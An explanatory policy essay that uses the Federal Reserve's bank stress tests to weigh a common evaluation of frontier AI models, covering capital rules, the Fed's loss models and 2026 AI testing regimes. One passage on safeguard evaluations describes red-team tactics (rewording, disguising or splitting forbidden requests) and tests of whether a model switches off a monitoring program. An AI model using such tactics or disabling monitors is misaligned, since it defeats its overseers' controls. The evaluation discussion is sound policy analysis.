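# What the Federal Reserve's stress tests suggest for a common evaluation of frontier AI developers

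## What bank stress tests and AI evaluations measure

A bank stress test calculates how much money a bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession and how much capital, meaning its owners' money, would remain. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is the US central bank and supervises the largest banking companies, runs such a test every year with its own models. It applies the same hypothetical recession to every tested bank and ordinarily uses the results to set part of the capital that each bank must hold. An AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do, or how well its developer has protected it against harmful use. AI developers run many of these evaluations on their own models, with their own methods. In a common evaluation, every leading developer would take the same test, and one body would score them all in the same way. This would bring AI closer to the arrangement that large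 American banks have had since 2009.

### How capital absorbs a loss

A bank might have loans and other assets worth 100, funded by 90 of debt, mostly customers' deposits, and 10 from its owners. That 10 is the bank's equity, the main component of its capital. If some borrowers default and the loans lose 4 in value, the bank still owes its depositors and other creditors 90, so the owners bear the whole loss.

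| | Before the loss | After a loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 96 |
| Debt | 90 | 90 |
| Equity | 10 | 6 |

A loss of 12 would make the bank insolvent, with assets of 88 against debts of 90. Capital in this sense is a source of funding, and the bank has lent out the owners' 10 along with everything else rather than setting it aside. The 10 protects depositors because the bank does not have to repay it.

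Governments care about the size of this cushion because they guarantee deposits. When an American bank fails, a federal agency repays insured deposits, and one failure can set off others. *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, explains that capital requirements make losses fall on the owners' money before the public's. The requirements also leave a bank less room to lend and grow, because it must fund more of its assets with equity.

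Comparing 10 of equity with 100 of assets treats a government bond and a risky loan alike. Regulators therefore give each class of asset a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts in the calculation. US Treasury bonds have a weight of 0%, most home mortgages 50% and most loans to companies 100%. Suppose the bank above has 20 in Treasury bonds, 40 in mortgages and 40 in company loans. Its risk-weighted assets are then 0 + 20 + 40 = 60.

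The ratio that matters most in the Fed's stress test has common equity tier 1 capital (CET1) on top. This is the highest-quality capital, chiefly common stock and the profits that the bank has kept:

CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

If all the bank's equity counts as CET1, its ratio is 10 ÷ 60, or 16.7%. After a loss of 4 on the company loans, it is 6 ÷ 56, or 10.7%. A second bank with the same debt and equity, but with all 100 of its assets in company loans, would start at 10% and fall to 6.25% after the same loss. The regulatory minimum is 4.5%. Large banks must hold more than that, including a stress capital buffer based on each bank's stress-test result.

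### Why regulators wanted a test that looks ahead

The CET1 ratio describes a bank on one day. Its risk weights are fixed by asset category and can be wrong. The Congressional Research Service notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because these had a higher expected return than other assets with the same weight. The securities then suffered large losses that their risk weights did not reflect.

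A stress test projects the same balance sheet through a scenario, a hypothetical path of unemployment, house prices and other variables. For its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment would rise to 10%, house prices would fall by 30% and share prices would fall by 58%. Its models projected that the tested banks would lose about $708 billion and that their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, still far above the minimum. These results are conditional on this particular recession happening and do not include an estimate of how likely it is.

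The Fed and two other agencies began the first test of this kind in February 2009, during a crisis in which investors could not tell which large banks would survive. They simultaneously examined every US-owned bank holding company (the parent company of a banking group) with more than $100 billion in assets. These 19 firms held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke 2009), a speech Ben Bernanke gave as the Fed's chairman days after the results came out. More than 150 examiners and analysts worked on the test for ten weeks.

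The first bank stress test began with the banks' own figures. Each bank estimated its losses and earnings under two scenarios, and supervisors then questioned the estimates, adjusted them and compared them with the output of statistical models. Supervisors gave the banks common ranges of loss rates as a guide. In the worse scenario, these ran from 3% to 4% over two years for prime mortgages and from 18% to 20% for credit cards. According to the Federal Reserve's official account of the results, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a bank could depart from a range if it had evidence that its own loans would do better.

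The tests found large capital shortfalls that the ordinary ratios had missed. At the end of 2008 all 19 firms met the minimum capital standards, many of them comfortably. Yet in the worse scenario they stood to lose about $600 billion over two years, and 10 of them needed more common equity, $185 billion in all. Asset sales, conversions of other capital into common equity and better earnings than expected had already covered much of this, which left $75 billion to raise. The supervisors published the figures for each bank, although they usually kept examination findings confidential, and the Treasury promised capital to any firm that could not raise it privately. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, called the exercise one of the critical turning points of the crisis because it gave investors credible information about losses. He had been in charge of it, however, and its separate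 effect is hard to isolate because so many other rescue measures were under way in 2009.

Congress made the practice permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act's section on large banks, now in the U.S. Code in amended form as *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, requires the Fed to analyze every year whether these firms have enough capital to absorb losses in adverse conditions. When the Fed sets stricter standards for large firms, the section also requires it to differentiate among them "on an individual basis or by category", taking into account their riskiness, complexity and activities. Congress therefore wanted both regular tests of the whole group and standards that reflected differences within it.

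Meanwhile the Fed moved away from the banks' own estimates. By 2013 it had more than 40 models and detailed data on over 350 million consumer loans, and Bernanke expected that it would soon be able to project each firm's results without relying on the firm at all. A model that the regulator builds and runs itself is called a supervisory model. The Fed applies the same supervisory models to every bank because its principle of equal treatment requires that two firms with the same portfolio receive the same result for it. A bank can no longer use its own loss rate in the test, as it could in 2009.

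### Thirty-two unlike banks

The Dodd-Frank Act originally covered banking companies with at least $50 billion in assets, and a 2018 law raised the threshold for the Fed's own tests to $100 billion. Under the Fed's rule as of August 2026, the biggest and most complex firms take the test every year, while those in the lowest of four categories take it only in even-numbered years (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Supervisory Stress Test Requirements for Certain U.S. Banking Organizations*). This is why the Fed tested 32 banks in 2026, up from 22 in 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

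The banks in the stress tests run very different businesses. *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (Glasserman and Li, 2023) sorts the participants in the 2022 test into six groups. Diversified or universal banks lend to households and companies and also trade in financial markets. Regional banks mostly take deposits and lend. Consumer finance companies earn most of their money from credit cards and similar loans. Custody banks hold securities and process payments for investors. Investment banks trade in financial markets and advise companies on raising money. The sixth group is the US subsidiaries of foreign banks. The table below lists one bank of each kind from the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), plus Charles Schwab, which is mainly a brokerage.

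| Kind of firm | Example | Projected loan losses, % of loans | CET1 ratio at end of 2025, % | Lowest CET1 ratio in the test, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal bank | JPMorgan Chase | 6.7 | 14.6 | 12.6 |
| Regional bank | Citizens | 6.0 | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Card lender | Synchrony | 20.7 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Custody bank | Bank of New York Mellon | 2.0 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Investment bank | Morgan Stanley | 3.3 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
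| US arm of a foreign bank | DB USA (Deutsche Bank) | 4.2 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| Brokerage | Charles Schwab | 0.7 | 30.4 | 32.2 |

Much of the difference in banks' loan losses comes from the kinds of loans they make. Across all 32 banks, the Fed projected losses of 17.1% on credit cards and 1.5% on ordinary home mortgages. But heavy loan losses do not always cause a large fall in capital. Synchrony loses a fifth of its loans in the scenario, yet its CET1 ratio hardly changes because its projected revenue after expenses, $25.5 billion, more than covers its $16.7 billion of provisions for bad loans. DB USA loses a far smaller share of its loans, but its ratio drops by more than 8 percentage points. It has no such income to offset its losses, because the Fed projects that its expenses will slightly exceed its revenue even before any loan goes bad. Charles Schwab earns so much in the scenario that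 its ratio stays above its starting level.

An error in one part of the Fed's stress test affects some banks much more than others. A mistake in the credit card model could decide Synchrony's result but would not affect State Street, a custody bank with no card loans.

Projected loss rates can also differ widely between banks within one type of loan. For business loans, the Fed's projections range from 3.4% at DB USA to 48.5% at Morgan Stanley. The Fed attributes such gaps to the characteristics of the loans, but banks have often replied that its models leave out features of their businesses. As Glasserman and Li point out, banks are hardly objective critics of their own supervisor, but they do clearly differ, and a model made for one bank might well predict its losses better than a model made for all. Using a single model would then give up some accuracy for consistency.

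### Frontier models and two ways to test them

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights (unrelated to the risk weights used in banking), until the model performs well on vast amounts of text, computer code and other material. The resulting model is general-purpose. It can write software, summarize a contract and work through a chemistry problem, and its developer does not know in advance everything it can do.

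A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. To test whether criminals could use a model to break into computer systems, for example, testers set up machines that run software with security flaws, give the model tools and a limited amount of computing power, and count how many of the flaws it finds and exploits. The score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing power and extra training that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails with one attempt and no tools may succeed with a hundred attempts and good tools. A success therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a failure does not show that it lacks the ability, because better elicitation might have led to a success. Testers may also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, since a model that refuses the task scores zero even if it could do it.

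A safeguard evaluation tests the protections a developer places on its model. A developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that scan inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. Testers act as attackers. They reword a forbidden request, disguise its purpose or split it into harmless-looking pieces, and record how often they succeed or how many hours of skilled work it takes. Other safeguard evaluations test the model's own conduct. Testers might give a model a long task in which it could switch off a monitoring program, and measure how often it tries and whether the developer's controls stop it.

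Capability and safeguard evaluations can give very different results for the same model. Two developers might have models that are equally good at breaking into computers. One keeps its model on its own servers, behind filters, while the other publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without filters. A capability evaluation would give the two models the same score, but a safeguard evaluation would find much stronger protections on the first. The first developer could also change its safeguard result overnight by altering a filter, without changing the model.

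A capability evaluation is closer to a stress test's projected losses, since it concerns the harm that could occur without safeguards, while a safeguard evaluation is closer to the capital that absorbs those losses. The Fed can subtract the losses from the capital because it measures both in dollars. A count of exploited software flaws and a percentage of blocked attacks have no common unit, so whoever sets a rule for AI developers has to decide separately how much protection a given capability requires.

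Some governments have begun to test frontier models, but the arrangements are new and few developers have had much occasion to dispute a result. Banks have years of experience with both tests and disputes. How accurate is a single test for the firms it fits worst, when it is applied to firms as different as Synchrony and State Street? What chance does such a firm have of showing that the test is wrong about it, when the regulator built the test and may keep its workings secret? If the firm has no real chance, why should it or the public accept the result as legitimate?

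## How the Fed's model turns a portfolio into a capital requirement

In its stress test, the Fed feeds data about each bank and a single scenario for all banks into its supervisory models, which project each bank's income, losses and CET1 ratio over nine quarters. The drop from the starting ratio to the lowest projected one, plus an addition for dividends, becomes the bank's stress capital buffer. A bank that thinks its buffer is too high has to find a fault in the data, the scenario, the models or the buffer calculation.

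### The data that banks file

Most of the data come from one regulatory report, the FR Y-14. In it, a bank reports its business loans, securities and trading positions each quarter, and detailed records of its consumer loans each month. For business loans of $1 million or more, the bank reports the borrower's industry and country, whether the loan has collateral, and its own credit rating of the borrower.

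The bank supplies facts about its loans but generally not estimates of future losses on them. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) explains that this is because the Fed wants an assessment that is independent of the bank. Banks are responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the Fed checks the filings and asks for corrections when it finds errors.

The Fed does not model every portfolio. A bank may choose not to file details of a portfolio below a certain size, in which case the Fed applies the median loss rate of the banks with larger portfolios of that kind. This rule probably explains why ten of the 32 banks have exactly the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%, in the Federal Reserve's 2026 results. If a bank files data too poor to use, the Fed assigns a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile among other banks. This gives banks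 a reason to keep good records, but in both cases the projected loss depends on other banks' loans rather than the bank's own.

### The scenario

The severe scenario consists of 28 US and foreign economic and financial variables, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal to publish the models in full. The Fed first sets a path for unemployment, then chooses paths for the other variables that fit a recession of that depth. Its guidelines allow a smaller rise in unemployment if the economy is already in a downturn, so that the test does not make a real recession worse. The table compares the main US figures the Fed published for 2025 and 2026.

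| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output (real GDP) | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| Interest rate on 10-year Treasury bonds | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
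| Extra interest on BBB-rated company bonds | up 3.9 points to 5.0% | up 4.7 points to 5.7% |

A change in the scenario affects banks differently. A bank that lends against office buildings faced a harsher test in 2026 than in 2025, even if its loans were the same. A bank that mostly finances homes faced a slightly milder fall in house prices.

Banks with large trading businesses also face a global market shock, a sudden change in interest rates, exchange rates, share prices and other market prices. The Fed applies it to each bank's positions on a single day, October 17, 2025 for the 2026 test. Banks with large trading or custody operations must also absorb the default of one counterparty (the other party to a financial contract). The Fed picks the counterparty whose failure would cost that bank the most. Ten banks faced one or both of these additions in 2026. The Fed notes that their losses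 could have been different if it had used positions from another date.

### Twenty-one models, and one of them in detail

The Fed sorts the test's 21 component models into four groups. Credit risk models project losses on ordinary loans. Market risk models revalue securities, trading positions and other assets that banks carry at market prices. Net revenue models project interest, fees and expenses, including losses from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Aggregation models combine these projections, subtract taxes and apply the capital rules to calculate a CET1 ratio for each quarter.

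The Fed assumes throughout that the bank's balance sheet stays the same size. Otherwise, a bank could raise its capital ratio on paper by lending less, because the ratio's denominator is risk-weighted assets. The Fed calls this "shrink to health" and rules it out because it wants banks to have enough capital to keep lending in a recession.

For most types of loan, the Fed calculates the expected loss in each quarter as a product of three numbers:

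Loss = PD × LGD × EAD

PD, the probability of default, is the chance that the borrower stops paying in that quarter. LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the balance that the bank fails to recover after a default. EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default.

The Fed's corporate loan model starts with a PD for each borrower. If the borrower has publicly traded shares, the Fed uses a PD specific to that company, taken from a model that links credit risk to the company's value. Otherwise, it uses the average PD for companies in the same industry, country and rating group. The corporate loan model then raises or lowers the PD as unemployment, bond spreads and other scenario variables change. The Fed estimates the strength of these effects from past data, separately for different industries, countries and ratings.

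The starting LGD depends mainly on the business line that made the loan and on whether the loan has collateral. It then changes with the PD. For an ordinary loan, the EAD is simply the outstanding balance. A company with a credit line, however, often draws more money as it runs into trouble, so the Fed adds part of the unused amount:

EAD = balance drawn + drawdown rate × (credit limit − balance drawn)

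Suppose a manufacturer has drawn $6 million of a $10 million credit line, and the drawdown rate is 50%. (All values in this example are invented.) The EAD is $6 million + 0.5 × $4 million = $8 million. In a normal quarter, with a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 40%, the expected loss is 0.005 × 0.40 × $8 million = $16,000. If the scenario raises the PD to 2% and the LGD to 45%, the expected loss is $72,000. The loss is 4.5 times as large, although the PD only quadrupled, because the bank also recovers less from each default. The Fed repeats this calculation for each loan and each quarter and adds up the results.

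The bank has no say over the equations, but its judgment still affects the projected losses through the credit rating it gives the borrower. The Fed converts each bank's ratings to a standard scale. Even so, if two banks lend to the same private company and one rates it a full grade lower, the model can project different losses for them.

The Fed uses less detailed methods for some smaller categories, such as student loans and small-business loans. For these, it relates past net charge-offs (the amounts banks wrote off, minus what they later recovered) to economic conditions, then applies the resulting loss rate to the bank's balance.

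### What equal treatment requires

These choices follow seven principles that the Fed adopted in 2019 after public comment. Its projections should be forward-looking, independent of the firms' own, consistent and comparable across firms, simple where appropriate, robust and stable, conservative, and able to capture the effect of economic stress.

To meet them, the Fed generally builds what it calls industry-level models. It fits each model to data from many banks and then applies it to all of them. If *i* stands for a bank, a loan model has the form

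projected loss*ᵢ* = *f*(data*ᵢ*, scenario; parameters)

The parameters are the numbers that determine, for instance, how much a rise in unemployment increases defaults. Only the data carry the subscript *i*. The Federal Reserve treats banks equally by applying the same scenario and parameters to all of them, so their results can differ only because they filed different data.

The Fed gives two reasons for this policy. Using the same models for every bank makes results easier to compare, because differences between banks' results cannot come from differences in the models. An industry-level model also avoids assuming that a bank's future will resemble its past. A lender with few defaults may have chosen its borrowers well, or it may not have been through a bad recession yet, and its own record might not be enough to tell which.

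The policy also makes projections less accurate for some banks. If a bank is unusually good at collecting overdue debts, and nothing on the reporting form shows this, the model projects the same loss as it would if the bank were bad at it. The Fed generally refuses to adjust results for individual firms afterward, and it accepts that its principles keep the models from capturing every feature of a firm. How much accuracy the Fed loses this way is a statistical question.

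The Fed applies equal treatment most strictly to loan losses. Most of its revenue and expense models include terms specific to each bank, because the available data are not detailed enough and a bank's own history has predicted its income better than the industry's history has. The Fed also estimates some items separately for groups of similar firms. For trading losses, it relies on the banks' own calculations of how much their positions would gain or lose as market prices move. It also relies mainly on banks' estimates when adjusting for the risk that counterparties in derivative contracts fail to pay.

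The Fed has also added details to the common models to reflect differences between firms. For the 2026 test, it broadened its treatment of credit card partnerships, in which a bank shares revenue, losses or profits with another company. It also finished changing its model of pay, which now accounts for how much a bank pays in commissions and stock. When sales fall, for instance, a brokerage's pay bill can fall further than that of a bank with mostly fixed salaries. These changes still treat banks equally, because any bank with the same arrangements would get the same adjustment.

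A common evaluation of AI built on the same principle would give every frontier model the same tasks, tools, computing budget and scoring, so that scores would differ only because the models differed. But even with years of detailed data, the Fed still uses firm-specific terms and firms' own estimates where a common model works poorly. An AI evaluator would probably need exceptions too, and would have to decide who qualifies for them.

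### The results in 2026

Loans accounted for $625 billion of the $708 billion in projected losses. This included $203 billion on credit cards, $158 billion on business loans, and $77 billion on domestic commercial property loans. Home mortgages lost only $23 billion, despite the 30% fall in house prices. The rest of the total was $37 billion in trading and counterparty losses, $7 billion on securities, and $39 billion in other losses, such as those on loans carried at market prices.

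The table shows how the Federal Reserve gets from revenue to income for all 32 banks combined. Provisions are the amounts banks charge against income to cover loan losses, including losses they expect but have not yet suffered, so they differ slightly from the loan losses themselves.

| Item | Nine-quarter total, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue minus expenses, before loan losses | 719.0 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −634.7 |
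| Credit losses on securities | −6.5 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37.1 |
| Other losses | −39.5 |
| Income before tax | 1.2 |

The banks as a group roughly break even, but their combined CET1 ratio falls to a low of 11.2% in the fourth quarter of the projection before recovering to 12.7% by the ninth. This happens mainly because banks record many of the losses earlier than the revenue. The Fed assumes that at the end of every quarter a bank must have provided for the next four quarters of loan losses, so the bank records the cost of defaults before they happen. The Fed also books the market shock and the counterparty default in the first quarter, while revenue accumulates over all nine. The lowest ratio determines the buffer, so two models that project the same total losses for a bank can still produce different requirements if they project different timing for those losses.

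All 32 banks stayed above the 4.5% minimum. The lowest projected ratio was 6.7%, at First Citizens, a regional bank. Income before tax was negative at 17 banks and ranged from a loss of 3.6% of assets to a gain of 7.4%, so the group's break-even figure is a poor guide to any single bank's result.

*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the combined drop of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. The Federal Reserve found that projected loan losses had grown, partly because banks had lent about 10% more during 2025 and partly because bond spreads and commercial property prices worsened more in the new scenario. Higher projected interest income more than offset this increase. Projected interest income rose both because interest rates fell less in the 2026 scenario and because the models project more interest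 income under stress for banks that have recently earned more of it.

A year of higher earnings can therefore improve a bank's result even if its loans are no safer. This is reasonable if those earnings would survive a recession, but misleading if they came from a lending boom that a recession would end. The year-to-year comparison is also imperfect because fewer banks took the test in 2025.

### From the lowest ratio to the buffer

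The Fed calculates a bank's stress capital buffer from three figures:

Stress capital buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned common dividends

Each is a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If the result is below 2.5%, the buffer is 2.5%. Dividends count because the Fed expects a bank to be able to pay them for a year while absorbing losses. Before 2020 the Fed's capital review was stricter. The Fed assumed that banks would continue all planned dividends and share buybacks under stress, and required them to hold enough capital in advance for nine quarters of both.

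Consider a bank with a starting ratio of 13.0%, a lowest projected ratio of 10.2% and planned dividends of 0.6% of risk-weighted assets:

13.0% − 10.2% + 0.6% = 3.4%

The buffer is added to the 4.5% minimum, so the bank needs a CET1 ratio of 7.9%. Its starting ratio of 13.0% is well above this. If the ratio fell below 7.9%, the bank would face limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, even if it still met the 4.5% minimum.

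Now suppose the bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and the models overstated its losses, so its lowest ratio should have been 10.7% and its buffer 2.9%. The half-point error raises its capital requirement by 0.005 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion. The bank must fund that much more of its assets with equity, which it could otherwise have paid out to shareholders or used to support new loans.

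A fairly small error in a loan model can have this effect. The Fed applies a 21% tax rate to projected income, so a $2.5 billion error in capital corresponds to an error of about $3.2 billion in pre-tax losses. For a bank with $300 billion of loans, that is roughly one percentage point on the loss rate, provided that the whole error falls before the low point. The average loan loss rate in the 2026 test was 6.9%, so an overestimate of about 15% would be enough.

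The floor protects some banks from such errors. If the models project a fall of 1.0 point for a bank that plans dividends of 0.6%, the formula gives 1.6%, but the floor raises the bank's buffer to 2.5%. A half-point error in either direction would not change that buffer. The table below, drawn from the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2025), shows the requirements that took effect in October 2025 for several of the banks compared earlier. The surcharge applies only to the most systemically important banks.

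| Bank | Minimum, % | Stress capital buffer, % | Surcharge, % | Total CET1 requirement, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Citizens | 4.5 | 4.5 | none | 9.0 |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Morgan Stanley | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| DB USA | 4.5 | 11.5 | none | 16.0 |
| Charles Schwab | 4.5 | 2.5 | none | 7.0 |

Of the 31 banks on the full list, 12 had buffers at the floor. These banks had less to gain from a more accurate model than Morgan Stanley or DB USA, whose buffers changed with the projections. The accuracy of the common model therefore matters most to the banks with the largest projected falls in capital.

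The 2026 results did not change any of these buffers, because the Fed had voted to keep them until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the Fed will average results over two years under rules it finalized in September 2026. DB USA's figures suggest why banks wanted averaging. Its ratio fell by 8.2 points in the 2026 test, so the formula would have given it a buffer of 8.2% plus any planned dividends, instead of 11.5%.

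### What the calculation leaves out

The Fed's projection describes the bank as it was on the starting date. It leaves out new strategies and major changes to the business plan, so a plan to close a risky division doesn't improve a bank's result until the bank has closed it. The projection also doesn't cover a run, in which depositors withdraw their money faster than the bank can raise cash, because the Fed has separate liquidity rules for that.

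The Fed's model reflects the quality of a bank's management only indirectly. Its model of operational losses uses each firm's record of fraud, lawsuits and system failures, so past mismanagement can raise the projected losses. But no variable measures whether the directors understand the bank's risks or whether its traders can ignore their limits.

Alongside the numerical test, the Fed used to assess how the largest and most complex firms identified and measured their risks and decided how much capital they needed (Federal Reserve, *Regulations Q, Y, and YY*, 2020). It could object to a bank's capital plan based on this assessment. That power lapsed after the 2020 review for firms that had passed several such assessments (Federal Reserve, 2021).

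Examiners now judge capital planning, governance and internal controls as part of ordinary supervision. They also draw on company-run tests, which larger firms must run with their own models on the Fed's scenario. Examiners can require a bank to correct weaknesses, but no formula turns their findings into a stress capital buffer. A common evaluation of frontier models would need to be supplemented by a similar review of developers, since a model's score on a set of tasks does not measure how well its developer guards the weights or whether its managers would delay a release.

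## The common evaluations that frontier developers face in 2026

Large US banks must take the Fed's stress test, but frontier developers can decline the closest American equivalent for AI, a classified test of hacking ability that the federal government finished designing in August 2026. The European Union can compel a developer to be evaluated, but it has no standard test that all developers take. California and some other states mostly let developers choose their own tests.

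### The American benchmark for hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They were to consult officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

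The NSA, an intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects secret American communications, has the leading role. Its director decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The director also decides which models meet that threshold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

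A participating developer first asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These organizations receive the model early to help them protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

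Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its trusted partners on October 1 and to the public in November. The government could then have access from September 1. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so the developer could offer a week and still be within the order's terms.

The order does not require a developer to add any safeguard when its model crosses the threshold, whereas the stress test can raise a bank's capital requirement. The order's main effect is to let trusted partners use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get access to the model. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models for defense where appropriate.

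The benchmark is a capability evaluation that covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. The order also includes no test of a developer's filters or of how a model behaves when nobody is watching it.

Coverage is another weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

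### A framework that remains unpublished

The order also called for a voluntary framework for the government's dealings with developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials met their early-August deadline. A White House official announced the result on August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

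The White House invited Anthropic to discuss the tests the next day, and reportedly OpenAI and Google as well. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The public therefore did not know which developers had agreed to the tests or how their models had scored, whereas the Fed publishes the names and results of the banks it tests.

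Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that large companies had read the framework, while the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish it. The White House had not done so as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

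The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration has since declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government was still keeping its reviews of models secret on December 6, according to VandeHei's (2026) *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

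Keeping the test tasks secret can stop developers from training their models on them, but that purpose doesn't seem to require secrecy about who takes part, how long a review lasts or what happens afterward.

### Whether the American review is voluntary in practice

Section 3 of the order does not authorize a mandatory license or any other required permission to release a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless thought that developers could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods and the trusted-partner arrangement.

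The government already seems to do more than invite developers to take part. By July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The administration also asked developers to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

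VandeHei did not identify the rejected models or explain what part the benchmark played, so his account is weak evidence about the test. The order gives the NSA no power to reject a model, so either the administration relied on another authority or the developers complied without being required to.

Intelligence officials have gained a larger role in AI policy. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's office oversees the NSA.

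If the government can in practice stop a release, a developer faces a binding test without published rules, whereas a bank at least knows the formula that turns its stress test result into a capital requirement.

### Government testing institutes

Before the order, the main federal tester of frontier models was a small center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the tests.

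The center's position has since become less certain. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, and by October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House. Reuters relayed this account from The Information in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its tests may be as good as before, but outsiders are less able to check them.

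NIST has set up a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. It grades models' performance in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Grading models on the same data makes their scores comparable, which is one element of a common evaluation. But NIST is not a regulator and cannot make a developer take part.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also relies on developers' consent. It writes and runs its own tests, including tests of hacking ability, knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, and safeguards. In 2024 it joined its American counterpart to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the two institutes published their findings. The British institute can give the same tasks to every model it receives. But it has no legal power to demand a model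 or to delay the release of one that does badly, so a developer may ignore its advice after a poor result.

### The European Union's evaluation powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered on the European market, wherever their developers are based. It places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can therefore know in advance that the stricter rules probably apply, whereas under the American order it has to take a secret test to find out.

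Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also have testers attack the models to look for weaknesses. These requirements fall short of a common evaluation because the Act does not specify the tasks, the computing budget or the scoring, and the developers run the tests.

A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and developers may sign it as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine:

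- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over a model

Each signatory writes its own safety framework, defines its own levels of risk and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Developers share a list of dangers, but they can test for the same danger in different ways and set different limits on acceptable risk.

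Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It may order an evaluation when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.

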